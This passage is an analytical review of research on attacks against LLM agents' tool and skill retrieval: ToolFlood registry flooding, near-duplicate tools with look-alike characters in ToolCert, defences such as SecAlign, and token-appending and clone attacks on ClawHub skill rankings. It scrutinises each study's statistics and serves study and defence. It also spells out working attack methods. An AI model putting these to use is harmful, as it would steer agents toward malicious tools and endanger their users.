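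The expected coverage follows from the settings. Any given query has a 20 in 100 chance of being in each sample, so over 1,000 rounds of ten tools the expected number of tools that cover it is at least

1,000 × 10 × 0.2 × p = 2,000p

If p were only 1 in 400, the pool would still contain five covering tools for the query on average.

The proof doubtfully treats the 10,000 tools as independent trials, which would give the coverage count at least a binomial distribution. The ten tools in each round share a sample, so a query missing from that sample can lose coverage from all ten. If p were 1 and tools covered only sampled queries, the coverage count would have a standard deviation of about 126, compared with 40 under the binomial formula.

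The conclusion still holds despite this problem. The rounds are independent, and each has at least a 0.2p chance of producing a covering tool for the query. As the number of rounds grows, the chance that the query has too few covering tools to meet any fixed quota goes to zero. There are finitely many queries, so the chance that any of them falls short also goes to zero.

The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes p is positive for every query, which may not hold in practice. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-4o-mini might never write a general description that covers an oddly worded query, and in that case more rounds would not help. The theorem also assumes a pool of unlimited size and covers only the queries the attacker already has, so it doesn't show that a small set of tools will dominate new queries.

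### From coverage to domination

A separate bound connects coverage with TDR. It assumes that the attacker knows the retriever and the benign tools, which the ToolFlood attacker does not. Such an attacker could choose δ so that at most a small share α of queries has a benign tool within that distance. Let c be the share of queries that have k covering tools. Jawad and Brunel treat the attacker's distances and the benign distances as independent and obtain

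TDR ≥ c(1 − α)

ToolFlood justifies independence on the grounds that the attacker generates tools without looking at the benign ones. That isn't quite enough, because the distances to the attacker's tools and to the benign tools are measured from the same query. An unusual query may be far from both, so the queries with no benign tool nearby may also tend to be the ones the attacker fails to cover.

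The argument works without independence. Domination can fail only for the share 1 − c of queries that lack coverage and the share α that have a benign tool within δ. Even if these two groups don't overlap at all, they make up 1 − c + α of the queries, so

TDR ≥ c − α

With 98% coverage and α = 5%, the bound is 93.1% if independence is assumed and 93% if it is not. The difference is α(1 − c), which is very small when the coverage c is close to 100%.

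### Testing the threshold

A smaller δ makes it less likely that a benign tool also lies within the threshold, but each of the attacker's tools then covers fewer queries, so the attacker needs more tools. Jawad and Brunel tested this on ToolBench by varying δ with the other settings fixed. "TDR among covered queries" counts only queries that at least five of the attacker's tools cover.

| δ | Attacker's tools | TDR | TDR among covered queries |
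|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 282 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 203 | 96% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 149 | 86% | 94% |
| 0.35 | 104 | 76% | 82% |
| 0.40 | 71 | 64% | 72% |
| 0.45 | 55 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.50 | 37 | 30% | 32% |
| 0.55 | 24 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.60 | 16 | 14% | 15% |

The results fit the theory well. At thresholds of 0.20 and 0.25, coverage always led to domination, as expected if benign tools are almost never that close. At 0.45, it did so about half the time. The average distance to the nearest benign tool across the ten tasks is 0.47, so about half of the covered queries should have a benign competitor within 0.45.

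At a threshold of 0.20, TDR was only 94%, even though no benign tool outranked the attacker's tools on a covered query. The remaining failures are presumably queries that fewer than five tools covered. Tightening the threshold further would not fix this, since it makes coverage harder.

The small differences in the table don't mean much. Every TDR is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the test used only 50 queries. If so, the gap between 94% and 96% is a single query. The decline from above 90% to 14% is far too large to be chance. The retriever was text-embedding-3-small, which was also the shadow model in the paper's main runs. The table therefore supports the covering argument for the case where the attacker's distances are accurate. An attacker with a different shadow model would have another source of error.

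The threshold of 0.3 in the main experiments is a compromise. Lowering it to 0.25 required 54 more tools and raised TDR by ten points. Raising it to 0.60 cut the set to 16 tools, each contributing about 31 of the 500 coverages, but benign tools were then usually closer to the query. Those 16 tools filled the list for only 14% of queries, but the selector, GPT-4o-mini, picked one of them for 34%.

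## ToolFlood: what the experiments measured

In their main experiment on ToolBench, Jawad and Brunel filled the whole retrieved list with the attacker's tools for 91% of test queries, using an average of 145 tools per task. They published this result in March 2026 and kept it in a November 2026 revision, which adds the threshold test, a breakdown by task, more models and an estimate of the attack's cost. The March version gave both 100 and 150 as the number of queries per task, and the revision confirms 150.

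### The setup

The experiments covered ten tasks on MetaTool (199 benign tools) and ten on ToolBench (11,759 benign tools). Each task had 50 held-out queries, for a total of 500 test queries per benchmark. The retriever returned five tools per query (k = 5). Jawad and Brunel call the main setting black-box because the attacker never queries the target system, but the attacker correctly guessed both k and the retriever.

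The queries vary in how clearly they indicate which tool is needed. One ToolBench query asks for the best route between several destinations, while another asks about a message sent through D7SMS, a text-message service. Some MetaTool queries ask for advice that a language model could give without any tool, such as how to polish a résumé for a managerial job.

Jawad and Brunel compared ToolFlood with two other attacks. The first, random injection, adds 200 ordinary-looking tools unrelated to the target task. In the second, adapted from PoisonedRAG, the attacker publishes one tool for each of the 100 construction queries. Each tool's description consists of the query, word for word, and one generated sentence close to it in meaning.

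### Domination and selection

The last three columns give the ASR with each selector.

| Benchmark | Attack | Tools per task | TDR | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Random injection | 200 | 0% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ToolBench | PoisonedRAG, adapted | 100 | 82% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| ToolBench | ToolFlood | 145 | 91% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| MetaTool | Random injection | 200 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
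| MetaTool | PoisonedRAG, adapted | 100 | 95% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| MetaTool | ToolFlood | 171 | 97.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99% |

Injecting random tools achieved very little, even in large numbers. On MetaTool, the 200 random tools outnumbered the benign ones. If the retriever had chosen its five tools at random, about half would have been the attacker's, yet no selector picked an attacker's tool for more than 4.6% of queries. The retriever is therefore effective against irrelevant tools. Random injection is a weak baseline, though, and it can't show how much ToolFlood gains from greedy selection rather than from writing tools on the right topic.

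PoisonedRAG, the more informative comparison, does surprisingly well for an attack that writes only one tool per query, given that domination requires five. This is probably because the queries within a task resemble one another. A new question about air quality, for example, is close to several of the construction queries, and therefore to the tools that quote them.

ToolFlood's TDR on ToolBench is nine points higher. With 500 test queries, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, although queries from the same task are not fully independent. But ToolFlood also used 45 more tools per task, so the table doesn't show that it is better with the same number of tools. The difference in ASR is only three or four points. An attacker who just wanted the agent to call a malicious tool could use the simpler method, but its descriptions open with a user's question and would look odd in a registry.

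When Shi and colleagues used PoisonedRAG as a baseline for ToolHijacker, they measured a much lower ASR on ToolBench, 58.3%. The newer adaptation uses 100 tools per task, which probably explains much of the difference.

ASR exceeds TDR in every row, so the selectors often chose an attacker's tool when a benign one was available. With ToolFlood on ToolBench, 9% of queries had at least one benign tool in the list. GPT-4o-mini's ASR is 5.1 points above the TDR, so it picked an attacker's tool for at least 57% of those queries. GPT-4o did so for at least 40%. The attacker's tool descriptions contain no promotional passage, so the selectors seem to have chosen these tools because they closely matched the request and outnumbered the alternatives.

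There is no direct test of ToolFlood against ToolHijacker. In the March version, Jawad and Brunel explain that they left ToolHijacker out because its code wasn't public and its paper lacked the detail needed to rebuild it. With GPT-4o as the selector, the gradient-free ToolHijacker reached an ASR of 88.2% on ToolBench with one tool, and ToolFlood reached 94.6% with 145. This comparison is rough because the catalogues, queries and retrievers differ, so the six-point gap means little. If the attacker only wants a malicious tool to be chosen, the additional 144 tools seem to help rather little.

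### The budget is per task

Jawad and Brunel describe the ToolBench attack as an injection of about 1%, because 145 tools are 1.2% of 11,759. That percentage is for attacking a single task. The PoisonedRAG row shows this, since that attack creates one tool per construction query and has a budget of 100, the number of construction queries in one task.

Attacking all ten tasks would take about 1,450 tools, or 12% of the catalogue. The total might be somewhat lower because tasks overlap. For example, the food and fitness tasks both include questions about daily calorie intake, which one tool could cover. Running the ten attacks together wouldn't weaken any of them, because adding more of the attacker's tools can only increase their share of the places in a list of retrieved tools.

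The percentage is also a poor measure of the attack's efficiency. Greedy selection uses only the queries and the candidate tools, not the benign ones, so the number of tools it picks doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue. It picked more tools for MetaTool than for ToolBench, although ToolBench is 59 times as large. The 145 tools picked for ToolBench would be 73% of a catalogue of MetaTool's size. The absolute number is a better measure of how conspicuous the attack would be. ToolBench has eight suitable tools for its air-quality task, and an attack of average size would outnumber them by 18 to 1.

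On MetaTool, the attacker's 171 tools equal 86% of the benign catalogue and make up 46% of all tools after the injection. The TDR of 97.2% is therefore little evidence of what a small injection could do, though it confirms that the method works on a second set of tasks.

### Two answers for 30 tools

In the March version, ASR rose steadily with the budget across the ToolBench tasks. The revision reports results for a budget of 30 tools per task, but they are inconsistent. Two tables give a TDR of 84% to 88%, while the breakdown by task gives an average TDR of about 41% and an ASR of about 79%.

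Averaging cannot account for this, because the highest TDR in the breakdown is 72%, for air quality, and no average of the ten tasks could exceed it. Jawad and Brunel give no explanation.

The lower figure looks more plausible, at least if the 30 tools are the first 30 that greedy selection picks in the main runs:

1. Every tool that selection adds contributes at least one of the 500 possible coverages, so the last 115 of the average 145 tools contribute at least 115.
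2. That leaves at most 385 coverages for the first 30 tools.
3. 385 coverages can fill the quota of five for at most 77 queries out of 100.

To reach a TDR of 84% or more, the attacker would then have to dominate a fair number of queries without covering them. This can happen, but the upper limit of 77 is already generous because it assumes that no coverage goes to queries that fall short of five.

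In the threshold test, 71 tools gave a TDR of 64%. This supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the attacker selected those tools under a looser threshold. The two higher figures may come from different queries or settings.

If 30 tools achieve 84% domination, ToolFlood matches PoisonedRAG with less than a third of the tools, and attacking all ten ToolBench tasks would take only 300 tools, or 2.6% of the catalogue. If they achieve 41%, it is unproven that ToolFlood outperforms PoisonedRAG with the same number of tools.

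With 30 attacker tools, the selector picked one of them for 79% of queries (the attack success rate, ASR), although attacker tools filled the entire retrieved list for only 41% (TDR). It therefore picked an attacker's tool for at least 64% of the queries whose lists still included a benign tool. Going from 30 tools to 145 raised TDR by about 50 points but ASR by only about 16. An attacker can often get a tool chosen without hiding every benign one, which takes many more tools.

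### Other figures that don't match

The revision's text gives domination on ToolBench as 95%, but its main table gives 91%, as did the March text. Since 95% is close to the attack success rate, the text probably confuses the two measures, and 91% is the safer number.

For a set of about 145 tools, the revision gives three different TDRs: 91% in the main results, 86% in the threshold test (with 149 tools) and 82% in a third table. If the threshold test used only 50 queries, as its rounded percentages suggest, chance could explain the gap between 86% and 91%. Chance could also explain the gap between 82% and 91% if the third table used 50 queries, but not if it used all 500.

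Jawad and Brunel also state that the choice of selector changes the ASR by at most two points. The largest difference for ToolFlood in the main results is 1.5 points, but at least one table in the revised paper shows a difference of more than two points.

The March version also misdescribes the threshold, calling 0.3 the 5% quantile of the distances between queries and benign tools. On ToolBench, an average of 588 benign tools would then lie within 0.3 of each query, which is hard to reconcile with an average distance of about 0.47 to the nearest benign tool. The description makes sense if it refers only to each query's nearest benign tool. About 5% of queries would then have a benign tool within the threshold, which is consistent with the 94% domination among covered queries in the threshold test.

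The main finding holds despite these discrepancies, because ToolFlood scores far above random injection in every version of the numbers. However, a difference of five or ten points between two ToolFlood settings is not very reliable unless both results come from the same table.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong retriever

The March version tests what happens when the shadow model differs from the real retriever. The weaker shadow model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM), an open embedding model with about 22 million parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Each cell gives the ToolBench results, with TDR first and ASR second.

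| Real retriever | Shadow: text-embedding-3-small | Shadow: MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 91.0% / 94.6% | 84% / 91.2% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 91.8% / 95% | 88.2% / 93.7% |
| MiniLM | 78% / 92.7% | 82% / 92% |

Using MiniLM as the shadow model lowers domination by seven points against text-embedding-3-small and about four against text-embedding-3-large. ASR falls by less than four points against both. The attack therefore loses fairly little effectiveness when the attacker doesn't know which OpenAI model an agent uses and can't or won't pay for one.

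MiniLM is the hardest of the three to flood, even when the attacker also uses it as the shadow model. One possible reason is the fixed threshold. Embedding models spread texts out to different degrees, so a cosine distance of 0.3 can be strict in one model and loose in another. The number of tools selected may also change with the shadow model. The comparison doesn't include separate budgets for the two shadow models, so part of the difference between the columns could come from attack size rather than the mismatch.

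The table also has a labelling problem. It names GPT-4o-mini as the selector, but its first cell gives 94.6%, which is the main results' figure for GPT-4o. Their figure for GPT-4o-mini is 96.1%. The TDRs don't depend on the selector, so this doesn't affect the evidence on retrieval.

All three are general-purpose embedding models. A retriever trained on pairs of requests and tools should place suitable benign tools closer to the request, which would shrink the gap that ToolFlood exploits. But the training could also bring an attacker's tools closer, because their descriptions are about the same subject. *From Allies to Adversaries* (2024), which introduced an earlier tool-injection attack called ToolCommander, found that fine-tuning a retriever on tools does not protect it against injected ones. A Sentence-BERT model trained on tool retrieval also retrieved ToolHijacker's single tool for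 every space-image query. Neither result concerns a flood of 145 tools, but both suggest that specialised training would not be enough to stop one.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong k

The attacker sets the quota equal to a guess of k, so a wrong guess affects what the attack can achieve. If the guess is too high, the only drawback is that the attacker adds more tools than necessary. When the attacker's tools hold the first five places, they also fill any shorter list, so the TDR of an attack built for five cannot fall when the agent retrieves three.

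Guessing too low is more serious. If the attacker plans for five tools and the agent retrieves ten, the attacker's tools still take the first five places for 91% of queries, on the main ToolBench figures. But the quota doesn't guarantee the attacker any of places six to ten, and a single benign tool there prevents domination. The selector can then choose a benign tool, although at least five of the attacker's tools rank above it.

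The attacker can compensate by publishing every tool twice under slightly different names. Each copy would have nearly the same vector as its original, so together they would take the first ten places wherever the originals took the first five. This would require about 290 tools per task. The attacker might need fewer by setting a higher quota from the start, because they could then choose new tools that each cover several queries.

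### When users word the request differently

Whether the attack survives rewording has to be measured, because geometry guarantees almost nothing. For example, if a query's fifth-nearest attacker tool and nearest benign tool are at cosine distances of 0.30 and 0.47, the angles are about 46 and 58 degrees, which gives the attacker a margin of 12 degrees. Rewording that turns the query's vector by some angle could move it that much closer to the benign tool and that much further from the attacker's. Domination is therefore certain to survive only a turn of up to 6 degrees, which is a cosine distance of about 0.006. Almost any real change of wording could exceed that. However, the query usually won't move in the worst possible direction, and a change that brings it closer to benign tools will often bring it closer to the attacker's as well.

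The TDR of 91% comes entirely from the 50 held-out queries per task, which test whether the attack works on new wording. This is a mild test, because language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for many questions on one subject. The ToolBench examples that Jawad and Brunel list include "What are some easy-to-make keto recipes for beginners?" and "Suggest easy-to-prepare keto recipes for a beginner." Their list mixes construction and test queries without marking which is which. If one query in a pair like this was used for construction and the other for testing, the test partly measures how well the attack handles queries it has in effect already covered. The success of PoisonedRAG, which only quotes the construction queries, fits this suspicion.

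A stricter test would use queries written by people who had never seen the construction set, or by agents in the middle of a task. These queries may be shorter, mix two requests, or use a product's jargon.

### Outside the benchmarks

Jawad and Brunel acknowledge that a tightly curated registry might not let anyone add so many tools, and that the attack could be weaker against retrievers that combine embeddings with other signals. They ran the attack on copies of benchmark catalogues, not on a live registry. Their attack data consist of English names and one-sentence descriptions. On a public platform, the attacker's tools would also need parameter schemas, publisher accounts and probably some working code.

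The attacker also knows the kind of request in advance and has 100 examples of it. This is realistic for common subjects such as recipes or air quality, but less so for a company's internal requests. Each test ends after the selector makes one choice from one list, so the rates don't cover an agent that notices a useless result and searches again. The newest of the three selectors in the main results, GPT-5-mini, dates from August 2025. A newer selector might refuse more of the attacker's tools, but it wouldn't change the TDR of the first search.

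No other group appears to have published a replication. Jawad and Brunel say they have released their code and attack data, so others could rerun the attack with 30 tools per task to see which of the two answers is right.

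## LLMCert-T: near-duplicate tools that displace the right one

An attacker can hide a particular tool by adding a few close copies, which can push it out of the retrieved list while other benign tools stay in. LLMCert-T includes a test of this attack that estimates how often an agent still chooses a satisfactory tool as the attacker keeps adding plausible alternatives.

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh introduced the method as ToolCert in October 2025, in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. Its crowding test is called Top-N Saturation. In the paper, N is the length of the retrieved list and k is the number of inserted tools. These are k and B, respectively, in the ToolFlood notation.

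### A trial of ten rounds

The main experiments use 300 benign tools from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool calling. The benchmark names one correct tool for each query, the reference tool. Other tools may also do the job, so a judge that combines fixed rules with a language model decides whether the agent's choice is satisfactory. A trial has these steps:

1. The test draws a query in one of five rewordings and places it inside a short narrative.
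2. A language model, Gemma-3 4B, writes five near-duplicates of a suitable tool. They consist of metadata only.
3. A program makes the copies more convincing. It copies the parameter schema of a benign tool that the agent has already selected, replaces letters in names with look-alike characters so that a filter for exact copies misses them, and adds a marker such as a version number.
4. The retriever, MiniLM, ranks all 305 tools and returns ten (k = 10). The selector, Llama 3.1 8B, picks one.
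5. Gemma learns which tool the selector picked and writes five new tools, which replace the previous five.

The trial runs for up to ten rounds and counts as a success only if the selector makes a satisfactory choice in every round.

Gemma receives the user's actual request and the agent's last choice, which is much better information than the attacker has in ToolHijacker or ToolFlood. It also writes five tools for each request, whereas ToolFlood's 145 tools have to work for questions the attacker has never seen.

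### How five tools can displace one from a list of ten

Suppose k is still 3 and the user in the Lyon example needs the pollution forecast, the second-nearest benign tool at a distance of 0.48. If the attacker adds two copies of it at 0.46 and 0.47, the air-quality index stays first at 0.45 and the forecast drops to fourth. The attacker hasn't dominated the list, but the selector can no longer choose the forecast.

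In a list of ten, one inserted tool can displace the tenth-ranked benign tool, three can displace the eighth, and five can displace the sixth. The fifth-ranked tool would stay in the list even after five insertions, because it would fall only to tenth place.

A close copy lies at nearly the same distance from the query as the original, so small differences in wording decide which ranks higher. Suppose each of the five copies had an independent, even chance of ranking above the original. At least three would do so in half of all rounds, so an eighth-ranked reference tool would almost certainly leave the list at least once in ten rounds. A sixth-ranked tool would leave only if all five copies ranked above it, which has about a 27% chance of happening at least once in ten rounds.

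Yeon and colleagues found that the reference tool was missing from the list in 21% of trials in the first round and had dropped off it within ten rounds in 89% of trials. Displacement by the five inserted tools can easily explain the 21%, but not the 89%. The query and the benign tools stay the same throughout a trial, so the reference tool's rank among the benign tools does too. Five inserted tools could therefore displace it in 89% of trials only if it ranked sixth or lower among the benign tools for at least 89% of queries. A retriever that ranked it so low would be very poor, yet the agent chose a satisfactory tool for 77% of queries when the catalogue contained no inserted tools.

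One of the paper's examples suggests another explanation. In a trial about the current weather in Berlin, near-duplicates fill all ten places by the fifth round, which takes more than five tools. Each round may have added five tools to the catalogue rather than replacing the previous five. There would then be ten by the second round and fifty by the tenth, enough for complete domination, as in ToolFlood. The first-round figure of 21% is therefore the safer evidence of what five tools can do.

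### From successes to an upper bound

The main result for Top-N Saturation is that, with 95% confidence, the agent would succeed in at most about 20% of such trials.

The bound comes from the one-sided Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. If s of n independent trials succeed, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

The sum runs from i = 0 to s, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The left side is the probability of s or fewer successes when the true success rate is p.

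About 180 of the 1,000 trials (18%) succeeded. If the true rate were just over 20%, 180 or fewer successes would occur about 5% of the time. That result would be even rarer at higher rates, so the method rules out those rates at this confidence level.

A low upper bound is good evidence of a weakness, because even the highest success rate compatible with the data is poor. A small test can produce a low lower bound even for a good agent, so that is weaker evidence. For example, an agent that succeeded in all three trials would have a 95% lower bound of only 0.37.

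The first version of the paper reported lower bounds, as does the version on the ICLR website, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*. With 180 successes in 1,000 trials, the lower bound would be about 0.16, so the choice of bound makes little practical difference.

The 95% confidence level accounts only for random variation in the sampled queries and generated tools, not for errors by the judge. Yeon and colleagues compared 40 of the judge's Top-N Saturation verdicts with human labels and found that it had wrongly accepted two choices and wrongly rejected one. Correcting for the wrong acceptances alone would lower the bound from 0.20 to 0.15, but two cases are too few to estimate an error rate well.

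### What ten rounds do to the number

A bound of 0.20 applies to the share of trials in which the agent chooses well in all ten rounds, so its success rate in each round can be much higher. For example, if an agent made a satisfactory choice in 85% of rounds and the rounds were independent, it would get through all ten in 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of trials.

The results for shorter trials show a different pattern from independent rounds at 85%:

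| Rounds | Upper bound in the Top-N Saturation test | Success rate with independent rounds at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first round does the most damage. After that, the bounds fall slowly, which suggests that an agent that has succeeded so far has roughly a 90% chance of succeeding in the next round. Some queries are evidently much easier to attack than others, and the agent fails on most of the vulnerable ones early.

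The one-round bound is the right figure to compare with the attack success rates for ToolHijacker and ToolFlood, which also count single choices. It is 22 points below the agent's normal success rate of 77%. The reference tool was missing in 21% of first rounds, so displacement could account for nearly all of the additional failures, but some of the queries missing the tool might have failed anyway.

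Yeon and colleagues count one bad choice as a failed trial because some calls, such as one that leaks a password, cannot be undone. They also tested a relaxed rule for harmless mistakes, which lets the agent try again as long as it does nothing unsafe first. They ran this variant for only one round, so it has no ten-round bound.

| Rule | Upper bound, one round |
|---|---|
| No retry | 0.55 |
| One retry | 0.61 |
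| One retry with the failed tool removed | 0.67 |
| Two retries, with the result of the failed call in context | 0.73 |

A plain retry helps little because the agent tends to repeat its mistake, as we would expect if the suitable tool is missing from the list or the same copy still looks best. If the two attempts were independent, a retry would raise a success rate of 55% to about 80%.

With two retries and information about what went wrong, the bound comes close to the normal 77%. However, this information came from simulated, visible failures, such as an irrelevant result or a permission error. An attacker's tool could instead return a plausible but false answer, and the agent would then have no reason to retry.

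### When a satisfactory tool is always in the list

In the Distractor Selection test, the inserted tools look more authoritative than the suitable one but don't do the job. Yeon and colleagues also ran a control for this test in which the retrieved list always contained a satisfactory tool. The upper bound was 0.20 with ordinary retrieval and 0.43 in the control.

Better retrieval therefore helps considerably, but many trials still fail. The remaining failures are selection errors, because the selector had a satisfactory tool available and chose something else. Consistent with this, Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models choose it over competing tools.

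But the selector could have chosen well in most rounds even with a bound below 0.50. The bound is another ten-round figure, and independent rounds with a 92% success rate would produce about the same result. The control also can't show how many of the failures in Top-N Saturation came from retrieval and how many from selection, because the inserted tools in that test have a different purpose.

Two other settings suggest that selection matters there too. In the first, with one inserted tool per round instead of five, the Top-N Saturation bound was 0.47. A single tool can displace only the tenth-ranked benign tool, so displacement alone is unlikely to have caused so many failures. In the second, which used a catalogue built from OpenAPI descriptions of software interfaces, lengthening the list from ten tools to fifteen raised the bound only from 0.22 to 0.28, even though five inserted tools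 can displace a reference tool from the longer list only if it ranks eleventh or lower among the benign tools.

But if earlier tools stay in the catalogue, displacement could explain more of the failures in both settings. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the control with near-duplicates and reporting the result for each round.

However, a longer list lowered the bound in the Distractor Selection test on the same catalogue, from 0.23 with five tools to 0.17 with fifteen. The drop is small, but a longer list does give the selector more unsuitable tools to choose from.

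### Lexical search and five defences

Lexical search did not protect the agent. In the Distractor Selection test, the bound was 0.10 with BM25 and 0.17 with a hybrid of lexical and embedding search, compared with 0.20 with embeddings alone. The tool generator receives the request, so it can reuse the request's words.

The ten rounds make the gap between BM25 and embeddings look larger than it is. If the rounds were independent, a 79% success rate per round would give about 0.10 over all ten, and 85% would give about 0.20. BM25 may also have been worse at finding the right tool in a request wrapped in a narrative, even without the attack. The comparison lists no success rates without inserted tools, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the attack. There is no equivalent comparison for Top-N Saturation. Near-duplicates with look-alike characters in their names might do worse against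 BM25, which needs words to match.

Yeon and colleagues tested five defences, both against a generator that had no information about the defence and against one that adapted to it, for instance by avoiding keywords that the defence flags. The table gives the ten-round bounds for Top-N Saturation, where the bound without a defence was 0.20.

| Defence | Generator unaware of the defence | Generator adapted to the defence |
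|---|---|---|
| Defended retriever | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| SecAlign | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| StruQ | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Anomaly monitor | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The defended retriever and the perplexity filter helped most against a generator that didn't account for them, but lost most of their advantage once it did. The perplexity filter worked better here than against ToolHijacker's fluent descriptions, probably because look-alike characters and added markers, which an attacker can leave out, make a text less predictable.

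SecAlign kept the largest advantage after adaptation. It changes only the selector, so its benefit must come from rounds when the list still contained a satisfactory tool. With 1,000 trials per setting, its seven-point gain over no defence is too large to be chance, but the two-point gains of StruQ and the anomaly monitor could be due to chance.

None of the five had much effect in the Distractor Selection test, where the bounds ranged from 0.22 to 0.30 with an unaware generator and from 0.19 to 0.24 with an adapted one. Semantic deduplication, which removes tools with nearly the same meaning, targets near-duplicates more directly.

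### How closely the test resembles a registry

Yeon and colleagues now describe the inserted tools as a realistic sample of what an agent could find in an open registry. In the version on the ICLR website, they attribute similar tools to "a strong, adaptive attacker". That description is better because a publisher on a public platform normally can't read each user's request, see which tool the agent picked, and replace five listings before the next attempt.

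Yeon and colleagues expect a generator without this feedback to leave the agent's performance close to normal. Their results cast some doubt on that, because the bound already falls to 0.55 in the first round, when the generator has no earlier round to learn from. But the generator has still seen the request, and the experiments don't show how much of the damage depends on this.

The benign tools are another possible source of error. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted near-duplicates, defined as tools with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, among 2,724 BFCL tools and 2,756 real MCP tools. The rate was 16.7% for BFCL, where nearly all the matches were between tools from different tasks, and 2.8% for the MCP tools, where every match was between tools from the same server.

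Similar benign tools in a BFCL catalogue may therefore push the reference tool down the list even before an attack. This probably isn't the main reason for the low bound, since the OpenAPI catalogue gave nearly the same result (0.22). Catalogue size also had little effect, as expanding the OpenAPI catalogue from 300 to 1,300 benign tools lowered the bound only to 0.19.

The absence of near-duplicates across MCP servers suggests that five copies of another publisher's tool would stand out in a registry. A random sample could miss such copies, though, because it reveals a match only if it includes both the copy and the original.

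The selectors in the main experiments are also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In the Distractor Selection test, the only larger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was tested with tools that Gemma had refined against other selectors. Its bounds ranged from 0.40 to 0.55, apparently with one choice per trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's one-round bound was 0.50. Yeon and colleagues report no corresponding result for near-duplicates.

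## Skill registries: manipulated rankings among real packages

The attacks described so far were tested on benchmark catalogues, while research on agent skills has used packages from real public registries. An agent skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, such as planning a trip or preparing a tax return. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The agent normally reads only names and descriptions at first, and opens the full file once it has chosen a skill.

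In May 2026, the registry ClawHub had 64,000 skills and LobeHub had 288,000, according to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026). An agent with a few installed skills doesn't need to search. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex load the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context, according to *The Router Within* (2026), so there is no ranking to manipulate. Manipulation becomes possible when a person or an agent searches a registry, or when the agent's own library is too large to load, because a retriever (which papers on skills call a router) then ranks text that each skill's publisher wrote.

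*SkillRouter* (2026) points out that the router can read a skill's whole file, while the agent usually sees only the name and description when it chooses. This helps an attacker. ToolHijacker has to fit two passages, one for the retriever and one for the agent, into a single tool description, but a skill's publisher can put the retriever's passage in the body, where the agent won't see it before choosing.

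### Twenty tokens added to a ClawHub skill

Saha and colleagues downloaded 100 ClawHub skills, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts). They added about 20 tokens, roughly 1% of the average file's length, to the end of each skill file to bring it closer to a category query such as "travel".

In the main version of the attack, the attacker uses a small language model to generate candidate next tokens. The attacker adds each one to the file, embeds the result and keeps the four partial texts with the highest similarity to the query. After 20 steps, the attacker uses the best text found. The attack requires similarity scores from the embedding model but no access to its parameters.

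The experiment used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and two open models, bge-base-en-v1.5 and bge-small-en-v1.5. When the attacker optimised the text directly on OpenAI's model, the modified file scored higher than the original for 86% of skills and rose 6.69 places on average. The table shows rankings under OpenAI's model against the top 20 skills in the category.

| Model used to optimise the text | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
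|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 56% | 65% | 80% |
| bge-base | 14% | 27% | 51% |
| bge-small | 18% | 24% | 50% |
| (Random placement among 20) | 15% | 25% | 50% |

Text optimised on the bge models did no better than random placement. It beat the original file's score for about 80% of skills, but only by 1.3% on average, which moved the file up about one and a half places. A version of the attack that uses the bge models' gradients reached the top ten about 60% of the time. Transfer is much weaker here than for ToolHijacker, probably because ToolHijacker's text describes the task in ordinary sentences, whereas the published examples from the ClawHub experiment are strings of loosely related words fitted to one model's scores.

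The attack also did poorly on the bge models themselves, where it raised the score for only about half of the skills. File length is one possible reason. If 20 tokens are 1% of a file, the average file has about 2,000 tokens. The bge models process at most 512, so they would miss text at the end of a long file, while OpenAI's model processes about 8,000.

These results are for the queries the attacker optimised against. They don't show whether the text would also help with a longer or differently worded request.

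Saha and colleagues did not test the attack on ClawHub's live search. They simulated it with crawled data and this ranking formula:

score = lexical match + vector similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

With 579 downloads, the average for a ClawHub skill, the modified skill outscored the baseline in 74% of cases. If the added text raised similarity by 16.4%, the average in the direct attack on OpenAI's model, a similarity of 0.40 would become about 0.47. If the formula uses a natural logarithm, a competitor could cancel that gain with about 2.3 times as many downloads. A skill with no downloads starts 0.51 points behind one with 579, and better wording is unlikely to close that gap.

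New skills are therefore easier to outrank than established ones. Saha and colleagues also tracked the 50 newest skills on ClawHub for an hour. Modified versions won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the competing skills had gained downloads by then. Under the formula, two downloads are worth 0.09, more than the gain from the text in the example above.

An attacker can also publish many copies of a malicious skill. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested 440 queries on a catalogue of 327 real skills, with MiniLM as the retriever and k = 5. With fifteen clones of a malicious skill, at least one appeared in the top five for 93.2% of queries, and the clones took 2.84 of the five places on average. That left about two places for benign skills, so the attack fell short of ToolFlood's domination.

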